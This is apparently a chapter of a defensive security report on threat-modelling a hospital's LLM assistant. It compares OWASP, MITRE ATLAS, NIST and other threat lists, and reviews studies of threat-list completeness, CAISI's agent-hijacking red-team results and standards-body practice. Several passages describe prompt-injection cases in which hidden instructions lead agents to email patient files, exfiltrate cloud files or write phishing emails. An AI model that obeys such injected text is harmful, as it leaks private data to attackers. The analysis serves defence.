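Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says the count is low because teams work hard to prevent injection, so few successful attacks reach a public database. That may well be right, but the same argument could be used to explain away a low count for any threat people fear.

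Another possible reason is that the lists mix harms, weaknesses and techniques. When a letter makes an assistant send out a file, whoever classifies the incident might record the harm (disclosure) or the weakness (excessive agency) instead of the technique. Vulnerability databases also mostly record flaws in products that many organisations use, so an attack on one hospital's own assistant might never appear in them. The incident count is therefore probably not a good estimate of how often anyone will attack a hospital's assistant with a letter.

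Misinformation showed the opposite pattern, ranking near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record. Invicti attributes the gap to a change in how people use models, whose answers now feed tools as well as chat windows. An error that would once have misled one reader can now make a tool take the wrong action.

OWASP first published the list for agents in December 2025. It covers models that act, using tools and a memory that lasts between sessions, while the LLM list covers the model as a component of an application. The hospital needs both lists, because its assistant is a component when it summarises a letter and an agent when it sends an email. Several entries for agents have no close counterpart in the LLM list. For example, "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" concerns people who approve what an agent proposes because they have come to rely on it. This is the hospital's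 problem with tired approvers. "Rogue Agents" is the closest entry to the harmful actions that nobody instructed.

### Techniques in ATLAS and risks on the Coalition's map

ATLAS has a more uniform structure. It groups *techniques*, the methods attackers use, under *tactics*, their immediate goals, such as getting into a system or getting data out. MITRE bases the techniques on observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by security researchers, and publishes case studies that show how attackers combine the techniques.

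The ATLAS catalogue grows quickly. It grew from 66 to 84 techniques in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Enterprise Security in the Agentic AI Era*, an anonymous wiki and therefore a weak source for exact numbers. Whatever the exact numbers, a team that cites ATLAS should record which version it used.

The techniques are also narrower than OWASP's risks. *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas*, a personal project with no connection to MITRE, lists "LLM Prompt Injection" (AML.T0051) and "LLM Prompt Obfuscation" (AML.T0068) among them. In abuse case 1, the attacker obfuscates the instruction so that the scanning desk doesn't notice it, and the injection happens when the model reads it. A hospital that treats these as separate steps can stop the attack at either one.

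The Coalition for Secure AI built its risk map on Google's Secure AI Framework, which listed 15 risks, from data poisoning to "Rogue Actions". The map shows where in a system each risk arises and which controls address it, and assigns controls to the organisations that build models or to those that use them. These assignments can help a hospital that rents its model separate what it can fix itself from what belongs in the provider's contract. In January 2026 the Coalition added a list of twelve threat categories for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting assistants to tools.

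### NIST's taxonomy

NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is closer to a classification scheme than a list of priorities. It places each attack along five dimensions: the type of system, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The type of system is either predictive, such as a classifier that labels X-rays, or generative, such as the hospital's assistant.

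*Stage* means when the attacker acts. An attacker might corrupt training data before the model is deployed, or hide an instruction in a letter once the model is in use. The defences differ by stage because a hospital can inspect the letters it receives but not its provider's training data.

The attacker's *goals* are to compromise availability, integrity or confidentiality (here called privacy). For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on the system. The attacker's *capabilities* include control of training data, the model itself, queries, or documents the model will read. The attacker's *knowledge* ranges from full access to the model's workings to none.

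Abuse case 1 is an attack on a generative system at the deployment stage. The attacker's goal is to learn something private, and the attacker controls one document that the assistant may retrieve and needs almost no knowledge. Abuse case 5, the timing of a shared cache, has the same type, stage and goal, but the patient must be able to send queries and already be able to guess the text. From these descriptions, the hospital can see that restricting the email tool helps in case 1 but not in case 5.

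The index at the front of the March 2025 edition of AI 100-2 gives every attack a number. The generative AI part has 20 lines but only 13 different attacks, because one attack can serve several goals. Prompt Injection (NISTAML.018) appears under all four goals. A fifth heading, supply chain attacks, is a route of attack rather than a goal, so even this taxonomy is not quite uniform. In a presentation on the edition, Vassilev says that the index lets people refer precisely to attacks and defences, and makes it easier for companies to build products that check compliance.

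Adversarial machine learning studies attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of AI systems. Vassilev and colleagues leave out failures that involve no adversary, so their scope excludes the hospital's abuse case 10, in which a receptionist's routine confirmation reveals an illness. They describe their terms as a non-exhaustive starting point.

#### The draft of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft successor, SP 2400-102, by Hamin (2026) and four co-authors, including Vassilev and Oprea. It keeps the title *Adversarial Machine Learning* and the arrangement by stage, goals, capabilities and knowledge, but replaces "AI" with "SI", the federal government's new term.

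The main change is a greater emphasis on agents, which had a section of less than a page in the 2025 edition. In its announcement, NIST describes the draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems and the defences against them. The draft adds an index of attacks on agents alongside the general one, so people can cite those attacks individually.

A separate index could help the hospital, because the 2025 list has an entry that fits the letter's route into the model, "Indirect Prompt Injection" (015), but only the broad "Compromising connected resources" (039) for what happens at the email tool. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December 2026 and may change the draft entries afterwards, so a threat model that needs stable references should still cite the March 2025 edition.

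### Three abuse cases, looked up in every list

Abuse cases 1, 4 and 5 are a useful test because the failure occurs in a different place in each. In case 1, a letter makes the assistant email a patient's file to a stranger. In case 4, an employee copies files by asking questions they are allowed to ask. In case 5, a patient measures how long replies take to find out what others have asked.

The table also includes a newer list for comparison. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 14 threat categories from a forthcoming technical reference in Singapore and gives the routes of attack for each. For the Coalition, the table uses the 15 risks that the Coalition's map started with.

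| List | Case 1: letter triggers email | Case 5: timing a shared cache | Case 4: permitted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, LLM applications | Prompt Injection (technique), Excessive Agency (weakness), Sensitive Information Disclosure (harm) | Sensitive Information Disclosure (harm) | No clear entry |
| OWASP, agents | Agent Goal Hijack, Tool Misuse and Exploitation (techniques) | No clear entry | No clear entry |
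| MITRE ATLAS | LLM Prompt Injection, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (techniques) | No close match | Data from AI Services (technique) |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Indirect Prompt Injection (technique), Compromising connected resources (harm) | Leaking information from user interactions (harm), a loose match | No clear entry |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Prompt Injection (technique), Rogue Actions and Sensitive Data Disclosure (harms) | Sensitive Data Disclosure (harm) | No clear entry |
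| Singapore categories | Prompt Injection (technique), Sensitive Data Leakage (harm) | Cross-context Disclosure (harm) | LLM-based Application Misuse (harm), a loose match |

*The letter* appears in every list, usually more than once. It matches three entries in OWASP's LLM list, each covering a different stage of the attack. Injection gets the instruction into the model, excessive agency lets the model act on it, and disclosure is the result. The ranking doesn't show that these entries are connected, so a team that worked through them one by one could count a single threat three times.

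The entry on agency is the most useful of the three because the hospital can use it to decide what to change. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a company that sells security training, lists OWASP's three causes: unneeded functions, unneeded permissions, and actions that no person approves. The hospital's email tool could have all three faults. A team that looked only at the technique would probably focus on filtering letters and leave the tool unchanged.

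*The shared cache* is much harder to find. According to HackerDNA, OWASP includes observable timing and token lengths among the channels for Sensitive Information Disclosure, so the case belongs under that heading. But the heading names only the harm, and a reader who did not already know about cache timing would be unlikely to think of it.

OWASP's Vector and Embedding Weaknesses looks like a better match because it covers "semantic caches" and leakage between customers, but it describes a different kind of cache from the key-value cache in case 5. A semantic cache stores finished answers and returns one when a new question has a similar meaning. The key-value cache matches only identical text, so checking the similarity search would not reveal a leak in it. The hospital could therefore tick off this entry in good faith and still have the leak.

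NIST's scope explains why its index has only a loose match for timing leaks. These leaks come from storing and reusing work, which could happen in any fast shared system, and do not depend on the statistical nature of the model. The closest ATLAS technique, LLM Data Leakage, covers prompts that make a model reveal information, but a timing leak can occur even when the replies contain nothing secret.

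The Singapore category fits best because it explicitly covers the cache. Zhang and colleagues list "cache keying collisions", "stale context reuse" and "shared memory pools" as routes to disclosure between contexts. "Cache keying collisions" is slightly inaccurate for case 5, because a collision gives two different texts the same key, whereas in case 5 the key matches because the patient has guessed the text correctly. "Stale context reuse" describes the serving-engine flaw that copied values from one request into another well.

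*Permitted questions* have the fewest matches. Infosecurity Magazine's account of Sensitive Information Disclosure refers to data that leaves through an unauthorised channel, but the employee's channel is authorised. Unbounded Consumption covers mass querying, including copying a model through its answers. It would fit the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported, but an employee who asks about a few dozen patients per shift consumes very little.

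The only entry under NIST's heading "Misuse Violations" is Prompt Injection, which the employee doesn't use. "LLM-based Application Misuse", in the Singapore list, covers high-risk requests, repeated attempts to get past a refusal, tools with too many privileges, and automation that nobody reviews. The employee asks only ordinary questions, and the assistant never refuses. The category better fits abuse case 9, in which a patient who should not have an email tool uses it to frighten a former partner.

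ATLAS does better here, perhaps because it starts from what attackers do rather than what systems do wrong. Its entry "Data from AI Services" covers people who use their access to an organisation's AI services to collect sensitive information, which describes the employee well. But it does not give the hospital a way to tell the employee apart from an honest colleague who asks the same questions.

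### What the hospital gains from the lists

Checking each entry in the OWASP list against the hospital's ten cases reveals gaps. None of the ten involves a supplier, so they omit models and software packages that arrive already compromised. They also omit a patient who runs up the hospital's bill with requests that are cheap to send and expensive to answer. No case covers the assistant misreading a genuine dose, although the check against the prescribing record would catch some of those errors.

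The fourth question, from Hidden Context Exposure, is whether the standing instructions contain anything patients should not see. OWASP advises developers to assume that people can discover this text and to keep secrets out of it. If the hospital has put a password for the letter index there, it needs to move it. An hour with the list could reveal all four omissions, which a team might miss even after weeks of studying its own diagram.

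A single list is unlikely to remind a team of every threat. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises ATLAS and the OWASP LLM list for limited coverage of the life cycle, agents and harmful content. Cisco was presenting its own framework as the remedy, and OWASP's list for agents and NIST's draft have since narrowed the gap on agents. Still, the cache example supports the broader complaint about limited coverage, because five of the six lists either omit the case or place it under a general heading.

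The lists also give threats shared names. If the hospital writes "NISTAML.015" in a contract, the provider can look up what it means. OWASP's 2026 edition makes it easier to translate between lists, with an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, and specifies the version of each. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* points out that neither OWASP list is a compliance framework, and other documents, such as NIST's control overlays and ISO/IEC 27090, attach controls to threats.

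The same name can also mean different things in different lists. OWASP's prompt injection includes input from a legitimate user that changes the model's behaviour by accident, while NIST's taxonomy deals only with adversaries. A provider that reports "no prompt injection" may be using either meaning. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* describes a related problem with "jailbreak", the usual word for a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules. Cisco's first taxonomy separated jailbreaks from prompt injection, but researchers were likely to disagree about how to label the hardest attacks, so the second version merged them. The hospital's contract should therefore include the abuse case itself, with its steps, as well as the number.

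None of the lists contains the facts needed to judge whether an entry matters. The hospital has to use its own diagram, contracts and priorities to determine whether its patients and staff share an account with the provider, whether the provider is honest, and whether a wrong dose is worse than a leaked letter.

Applying the "lethal trifecta", a test by the developer Simon Willison, takes both kinds of knowledge. Under the test, an assistant is in danger if it can reach private data, reads text from untrusted sources, and can send information out. HackerDNA says OWASP now recommends the test before deployment. The list supplies this general rule, but the hospital has to check whether its own assistant meets each condition. The staff version meets all three. Limiting email to addresses on file restricts where the assistant can send information but doesn't stop it from sending information out,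 as the insurer in abuse case 1 shows.

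## How complete can a list of threats be?

One public list revealed four gaps in the hospital's ten abuse cases, and there are probably more. To say how many, someone would already have to know every threat. Researchers instead compare a list with a substitute for the complete set of threats, such as a catalogue, an expert's list or a set of planted flaws. The list's score depends heavily on the choice of substitute.

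### What trained people miss

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) measured how well 57 final-year master's students in computer science used STRIDE. In the main part of the study, 41 students in ten teams analysed a system for publishing digital newspapers. They had about 50 pages of documentation and a catalogue that broke each STRIDE category down into concrete threats. They worked in a four-hour lab session and then had about ten days to finish at home. Two of the researchers marked the reports.

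The average team found 21 correct threats, reported 5 incorrect ones and missed 39. On average, 81 percent of the threats a team reported were correct (its precision), but the team found only 36 percent of the threats that applied (its recall). Each correct threat took about 33 minutes to find, not counting the time to write it up. The other 16 students later analysed a version of the system that already had logins and access control, and their recall was 31 percent.

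The teams' results varied widely. One team found 53 threats and overlooked 2, while another found 8 and overlooked 52. Teams that spent more time did not find more threats. The students rated every step as easy or of normal difficulty, and Scandariato and colleagues had the impression that they did not realise how much they had missed. A team's confidence in its list is therefore poor evidence that the list is complete.

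Even the 36 percent figure may be too high. The researchers counted a threat as overlooked only if it was in the catalogue, which came from a 2006 book. A team analysing an assistant like the hospital's could therefore have scored 100 percent without mentioning prompt injection. If the team had mentioned it and the markers could not match it to a catalogue entry, they would have had to mark it incorrect.

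The participants were students and analysed only one system, so a professional team might do better. Scandariato and colleagues cite studies in which students performed about as well as professionals, but on other tasks, such as selecting requirements.

Other experiments have compared methods with each other. In an experiment published by Opdahl and Sindre in 2009, 63 students looked for threats using attack trees and misuse cases. According to Scandariato and colleagues, the results suggest that attack trees help people find more threats, but nobody assessed whether those threats were correct or relevant, so the experiment gives no rate of wrong or missed threats. Opdahl and Sindre had helped to develop misuse cases, so the result did not favour their own method.

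*Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* describes a similar experiment with practitioners at their own workplace, who also tended to find more threats with attack trees. Misuse cases tended to reveal threats from earlier stages of development, so a team that uses both methods may find threats that one method alone would miss.

### When language models draft the list

A language model can draft a threat model much faster than a team of students can. Judging the draft is harder, and researchers have used very different criteria.

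The most common way to judge whether a list of threats is complete is to compare it with lists made by people. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compares 56 threat models, which six tools produced for two applications with biometric logins, with four baselines representing the work of novices and experts. Software matched threats with similar meanings. The tools' threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but the tools did poorly overall and were especially weak at finding the threats that experts find. *AegisShield* (2025) also relies on text similarity, but uses threats from published case studies for comparison.

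A list of threats written by people can be incomplete, so a model scored against it can be marked wrong for finding a real threat. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested three models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models' output was less deep and reliable than the experts', but it included plausible threats that were not among the 745. A strict comparison would count those as errors, although they may be the most useful part of the output.

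Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, avoided this problem by using two applications with deliberate flaws. They gave each application's design, but not its list of flaws, to two tools: their own, which runs on GPT-5, and Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which derives threats from a fixed library. An expert then counted a flaw as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable. Their tool covered 65 of the 70 flaws. Microsoft's covered 39 and missed all ten flaws in a banking application's AI customer support.

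The 65 is a best case. The language-model tool covered 46 of the banking application's 63 flaws when it had only the application's diagram. Two runs with more documentation covered 54 and 52, and Adamov and colleagues reached 58 by merging them. They did not count false positives, so a tool could have scored 100 percent by listing every imaginable threat.

False positives take time to check. *threat modeling with llms*, a personal blog post about one sample application, is weak evidence, but it covers both missed threats and false positives. The author's own tool found 86 percent of the threats in a reference model, and 46 percent of the threats it listed were correct. A competing tool, StrideGPT, found 43 percent, and 14 percent of the threats it listed were correct. At 14 percent, a reviewer has to check about seven threats to find a correct one.

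*ThreatForest* (2026) uses a panel of language models to score machine-generated attack trees. The panel's ratings were within one level of those from a different family of models 97.6 percent of the time. This shows that the ratings are consistent, but both families may overlook the same threats, as *ThreatForest* acknowledges. The evaluation also did not measure how often the system invented threats.

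Sorting threats into STRIDE's categories is a narrower task, and models were unreliable at that too. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), which tested models on threats to 5G mobile networks, the best accuracy was 72 percent. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026), Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy tried 52 configurations of eight models and concluded that the gains from larger models were neither consistent nor sufficient. For the hospital, finding threats matters more than sorting them, because it would do little harm if a model filed the forged letter under tampering instead of spoofing.

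These studies used models that are no longer the strongest, so the low scores may understate the results a hospital could get today. But a newer model would not solve the problem of how to measure completeness. A score of 93 percent against planted flaws and one of 36 percent against a catalogue measure different things, and neither is a percentage of all the threats to a real system.

### When the attack is new

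A list can name the right threat and still give false confidence if the tests for that threat use only old attacks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested this in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025). CAISI studied agent hijacking, its term for prompt injection through data that an agent reads, such as the hospital's letters.

CAISI used AgentDojo, a public test suite that simulates four settings, including an office workspace and a bank. In each scenario, an agent working on a user's task comes across data with a hidden instruction to do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out that instruction. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo at the time.

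The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on a random selection of the workspace tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which they weren't designed for.

Anyone who relied on the 11 percent would have badly underestimated the danger. The experiment does not show why the gap was so large. The model may have learned to resist the known attacks in particular, or those attacks may have been weak. CAISI does not report how often the new attacks succeeded against the previous version of the model, which would help to separate these explanations. In either case, a defence that does well against a known list of attacks may do badly against someone who has a few days to experiment.

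The result casts more doubt on the hospital's tests than on its abuse cases. Abuse case 1, in which a letter makes the assistant email a patient's file, describes the 11 percent attack and the 81 percent attack equally well, because only the wording differs. A filter that recognises hostile wording might stop one attack and miss the other, whereas an email tool that accepts only addresses on file restricts both in the same way.

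CAISI also found that some harmful outcomes were missing from the test suite. It added tasks in which the hidden instruction told the agent to run a program from an untrusted address, send out all the user's cloud files, or write a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often followed these instructions. Better wording for the old abuse cases would not have revealed these new ones.

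Repetition also raised the average success rate for five of the malicious tasks, from 57 percent on one attempt to 80 percent when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. If every attempt had had an independent 57 percent chance, at least one of 25 would almost always have succeeded, so some attacks must have kept failing. An average can therefore hide both attacks that almost never work and ones that almost always do. CAISI recommends looking at each task separately, since stealing a user's files is more serious than sending a stranger an innocuous email.

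Newer models still have the problem. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest where more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. That is a low bar given an average of roughly 19,000 attempts per model, and the models differed sharply in how often they failed. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. A hospital that tests its assistant with published attacks should therefore prefer ones that have worked on a robust model.

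### What the NIST proof establishes

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev. According to NIST's summary, no fixed set of guardrails on an AI system can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof shows less about guardrails than the announcement suggests, and it does not show that every list of threats must be incomplete.

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) starts from a policy that forbids some prompts and allows the rest. All guardrails are computations, so he represents them as a "checker", a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and the program can verify a proof of it. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because prompts may have any length and anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding a harmless sentence.

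Gödel showed in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev adapts a later version of the argument by Gregory Chaitin:

1. Choose a number n. For a forbidden prompt x, consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n".
2. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement is true for infinitely many of them.
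3. Suppose the checker can verify the statement for some x. Someone could then write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts one, and outputs that x.
4. This program is short. Apart from a fixed part of length c, it only has to contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. For large n, c + log₂ n is less than n.
5. A program shorter than n therefore outputs x, which contradicts the statement that the checker verified. So the checker can never verify the statement for any x, even where it is true.

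The truth that the checker cannot verify is about the length of programs. Before stating the theorem, Vassilev gives "this prompt is forbidden" as an example of such a truth, but that statement is not about program length. A guardrail can block a prompt without proving anything about the shortest program that would output it.

Suppose the hospital let patients choose from ten fixed questions and rejected all other input. This filter would block every forbidden prompt, yet the theorem would still apply to it. Vassilev would need a further premise to conclude that some prompt always gets through, namely that no program can separate forbidden prompts from allowed ones. He argues informally that human language is too ambiguous for a finite set of rules, which is plausible for an assistant that accepts free text. But the proof does not establish this premise, and the program in step 3 has to recognise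 forbidden prompts to go through them.

Real models accept prompts only up to a maximum length, so Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for a finite set of prompts. In that setting, a complete table of forbidden prompts could exist in principle, but it would be far too large for anyone to build. In NIST's announcement, Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit damage and recover quickly, with the aim of making new attacks require more resources than attackers have. This advice is sensible, but CAISI's experiments are better evidence for it than the theorem is.

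The theorem does not bear directly on a list of abuse cases, because such a list does not have to classify prompts. One abuse case can cover infinitely many prompts, as case 1 covers every wording of the hidden instruction, so the number of possible prompts does not indicate how many abuse cases a complete list would need. The proof is relevant only to responses that depend on recognising hostile text. It is a reason for caution about those responses, but it does not show that they will fail. Lists of abuse cases are incomplete because people overlook things, as the students did.

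### Short lists and convenient omissions

W3C does not ask for a complete list of threats. In its guide, it considers a manageable set of important threats more useful than a very long list. In the student experiment, the teams would have listed 214 threats on average if they had written out every applicable threat for every element of their diagrams. Scandariato and colleagues calculate that one analyst would have needed up to 26 working days to do this for the largest diagram.

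Analysts can focus on the critical parts of a design without finding threats more slowly. *Finding security threats that matter* compared STRIDE with a variant with this focus in two industrial case studies, and both methods produced the same number of threats in a given time.

Jones (2026) objected on a W3C mailing list that nobody can know all the threats when a standard is written. Joe Andrieu, who works on threat modelling at W3C, agreed that no threat model will ever be complete. He asked whether the specification for styling web pages should cover fraudulent chips in a phone. In his view, anything missing from the threat model's diagram is out of scope. He describes a threat model as a form of self-disclosure, in which a specification's writers set out the threats they understood at the time.

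The people who write a threat model also draw the diagram it is based on. A provider could draw its entire service as a single box, with no key-value cache and no logs. That would put threats from shared caches and curious employees out of scope without anyone having to argue that they were unimportant. Even with an honest diagram, the writers decide which threats are important enough to list, and they may have a product to sell. When a threat is missing from a short list, a reader cannot tell whether the writers judged it minor, never thought of it or preferred not to discuss it.

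A long list does not fully solve this, because an awkward threat is easy to miss among 200 trivial ones. The hospital would do better to publish its ten abuse cases and keep its answers to all 88 STRIDE questions, including its reasons for dismissing threats, for reviewers who want to check the selection. This is compatible with the guide from W3C, which wants the diagram to identify what is out of scope and expects reviewers to ask whether important threats are missing.

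### Judging a list without calling it complete

A reader can look for gaps by checking whether each arrow and store in the diagram has at least one abuse case. The hospital's list has a gap at flow 10, which carries replies back from the provider. In abuse case 7, someone at the provider reads prompts, but nobody alters a reply in any of the ten cases. The dose check from case 2 would catch a changed dose but not a deleted allergy warning.

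Iyer, Jamshidi and Bray (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, applied the same idea to public tests of language models. They extracted attacks from 932 research papers and arranged them in a grid of four targets and six techniques. The three main test suites, including AgentDojo, covered at most a quarter of the grid. None of the six suites they examined tested for service disruption, although one published attack of this kind increased the number of tokens 46-fold. The hospital therefore cannot rely on those suites for abuse case 6, in which another customer stalls the engine.

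Such a grid reveals omissions as empty cells, but it doesn't show how well the filled cells are covered. AgentDojo tested for hijacking, but its strongest attack succeeded only 11 percent of the time where a better one succeeded 81 percent of the time.

The list should also state what it leaves out and why. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, observe that people usually leave their assumptions implicit. W3C advises groups to ask what threat would appear if each assumption were false. Having to give a reason also makes a convenient omission harder to defend. The hospital might write, "We do not consider replies altered by the provider, because the contract forbids it." A reviewer can then object that a contract does not stop an intruder on the provider's machines.

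Past incidents can be used to check the list without relying on anyone's opinion of it. The hospital could take last year's misdirected emails, misfiled letters and complaints, and count how many match an abuse case. The people who wrote the list should not have seen those records beforehand, for the same reason that CAISI held back some of its tasks and Adamov and colleagues kept the flaws from their tools. A poor match shows that the list is incomplete, but a good match is less informative because the records contain only what somebody noticed. If a patient timed replies to learn other people's questions, for example, there would probably be no complaint.

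Independent review works best if the reviewers write their own list before they read the hospital's. The overlap then gives a rough estimate of what both lists missed. If one team finds a threats, the other finds b, and m threats appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ a × b / m

Biologists use the same formula to estimate animal populations. Suppose the hospital finds 30 threats and the reviewers find 24, with 18 on both lists. The reviewers found 18 of the hospital's 30, or 60 percent, so their 24 threats are probably about 60 percent of all the threats, which would make the total about 40. The two lists together contain 36 different threats, so about four are still missing.

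The estimate assumes that the two teams work independently and that all threats are equally easy to find. When this is not true, the estimate can be too low. Adamov and colleagues' two runs on the banking application covered 54 and 52 flaws, and the merged result covered 58, so 48 must have been common to both. The formula gives a total of 58.5, which would mean that almost nothing was missing, but the application had 63 known flaws. Both runs used the same model and probably missed some of the same flaws.

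The hospital should therefore choose reviewers who differ from its own team. A second security engineer with the same training, or a second run of the same language model, will tend to repeat the first list. A nurse who works night shifts may know nothing about key-value caches but is more likely to point out that people approve emails without reading them.

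## How do the internet and web standards bodies publish threat models?

The IETF requires every RFC to include some discussion of attacks so that reviewers can question it. W3C expects the same of web specifications, and its June 2026 draft guide advises authors to base that discussion on a threat model.

### What the author of an RFC has to disclose

Every RFC needs a Security Considerations section. Those sections were often weak, so in 2003 Rescorla and Korver set out what belongs in them. A protocol does not have to resist every attack, but its authors must describe:

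- which attacks are out of scope, and why
- which attacks are in scope and fail against the protocol
- which attacks are in scope and succeed against it

Authors must publish the known weaknesses of their design along with its protections. They must consider at least eavesdropping, replay (recording a message and sending it again), message insertion, deletion and modification, and man-in-the-middle attacks, in which someone between two parties poses as each to the other. They must also identify possible denial-of-service attacks.

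Rescorla and Korver require authors to specify what protection they expect from an encrypted connection and what the combined system achieves, rather than simply telling people to run the protocol over one. Authors also cannot assume a firewall, because protocols designed for closed networks often end up on the open internet. If they want to exclude the open internet, they have to justify it.

Finally, authors should describe the risk that remains for users and operators once the defences are in place. This risk may come from a faulty implementation, a broken cipher, the failure of a related protocol, or a threat that the specification does not address. The wording is "should", which is weaker than the "MUST" for the three items above. A model paragraph on password logins shows how frank the description is meant to be. According to that paragraph, delays between login attempts help "only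 to the extent that attackers are impatient".

Suppose the IETF standardised the connection between the hospital's application and the provider's gateway. A short section that follows these rules might read:

- *Out of scope:* hostile instructions inside a prompt, because the protocol carries text and does not interpret it.
- *In scope, protected:* reading, changing or replaying prompts on the network. Encryption and message checks prevent these.
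- *In scope, not protected:* guessing the topic of a conversation from the size and timing of the reply's pieces.
- *Remaining risk:* the provider can read every prompt, and anyone who steals the hospital's access key can send prompts in its name.

This would be a reasonable section for a protocol, but it would dismiss the posted letter from abuse case 1 in a single sentence. The rules apply to one protocol at a time, so a hospital that bought only products based on exemplary RFCs would still have to write a threat model for the system it built from them.

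The format can accommodate abuse that breaks no technical rule. When Rescorla and Korver revised the security section for email as an example, they added unsolicited bulk mail, which a mail server cannot distinguish from other mail because the difference is almost entirely social. The hospital employee who copies files by asking permitted questions poses the same problem. However, no attack on the compulsory list would prompt an author to include such a case.

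Security reviewers check the result. In their advice to authors, which the IETF last updated in November 2022, they warn that a claim of "no new security considerations" is rarely true and that attackers don't have to obey the specification. For example, if an inference protocol required customers to send no more than a hundred requests a minute, that rule wouldn't stop an attacker unless the provider enforced it.

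### OAuth: a threat model and the rules that followed

The IETF has published separate documents on the threats to some protocols. The best-known example is OAuth 2.0, which lets a program use someone's account at another service without receiving the password.

The hospital could use OAuth for its email tool. The mail company's *authorization server* would ask an administrator for consent and issue an *access token*, a string the tool presents whenever it sends a message. The tool's software is the *client*, and the machine that holds the mailbox is the *resource server*. A token that permitted only sending would keep the tool from reading the mailbox or changing its forwarding rules.

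The IETF published the OAuth 2.0 specification in 2012. A few months later it published a separate threat model of about 70 pages, *OAuth 2.0 Threat Model and Security Considerations* (RFC 6819; Lodderstedt, McGloin and Hunt, 2013). It describes 50 threats, arranged by the parts of the protocol so that developers can look up the part they are building. Lodderstedt and his colleagues did not rate the threats, because likelihood and damage depend on what a company uses OAuth for. They expected companies to add threat models for their own deployments.

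"OAuth 2.0 Threat Model and Security Considerations" (RFC 6819) assumes an attacker with unlimited resources and full access to the network between the client and the servers. It also assumes that two of the three parties to the protocol may conspire against the third. This goes well beyond the Internet threat model, which assumes that the end systems are not compromised, so authors could evidently depart from that model where their protocol needed it.

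They also left out clients that are not tied to one deployment, such as a mail program that works with any provider, and proposed extensions that let clients register or find servers automatically.

#### What changed by 2025

The IETF published *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* as RFC 9700 (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) partly because attackers were still exploiting known weaknesses in OAuth software. The 2013 document had already discussed most of these weaknesses, but publication had not been enough to make developers fix them. This doesn't show how much worse things would have been without the 2013 document, but RFC 9700 contains more specific instructions and defences that are easier to implement.

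Other reasons lay outside the software. Banks, health services and governments had adopted OAuth for uses that needed more security than its designers had planned for. Browsers had changed how they handled redirects. Clients also increasingly worked with several authorization servers they had not known about in advance, a situation close to one left out of the 2013 document.

That last change allowed for the *mix-up attack*. A client works with two authorization servers, one honest and one controlled by an attacker. A user starts to log in through the attacker's server, which redirects the browser to the honest one. The honest server issues a short-lived code for the client to exchange for a token. The client still treats the attacker's server as the one handling the login, so it sends the code there.

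Requirements did change, as the table shows.

| Feature | 2013 threat model | 2025 practice |
|---|---|---|
| The user types a password into the client | Six threats, with countermeasures | Must not be used |
| The token comes back through the browser | Six threats, with countermeasures | Should not be used unless the client prevents certain leaks and injected tokens |
| The address to which the browser returns | Check it against a registered address | Must match exactly, with an exception for port numbers in some installed apps |
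| One client, several authorization servers | Mix-up attack not listed | Defence against mix-up required |
| PKCE, a one-time secret for each login | Not yet available | Servers must support it, and clients that cannot keep a permanent secret must use it |

The rule requires a plain comparison of the two addresses because matching patterns correctly proved too error-prone. Some servers had let clients register a pattern, such as any address within a company's domain. A server that matched the pattern incorrectly might then accept an attacker's site because the company's name appeared later in the address, and send the attacker the login code.

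With PKCE, the client generates a secret for each login and sends a hash of it at the start. It sends the secret itself only when it exchanges the authorization code, so someone who steals only the code cannot use it.

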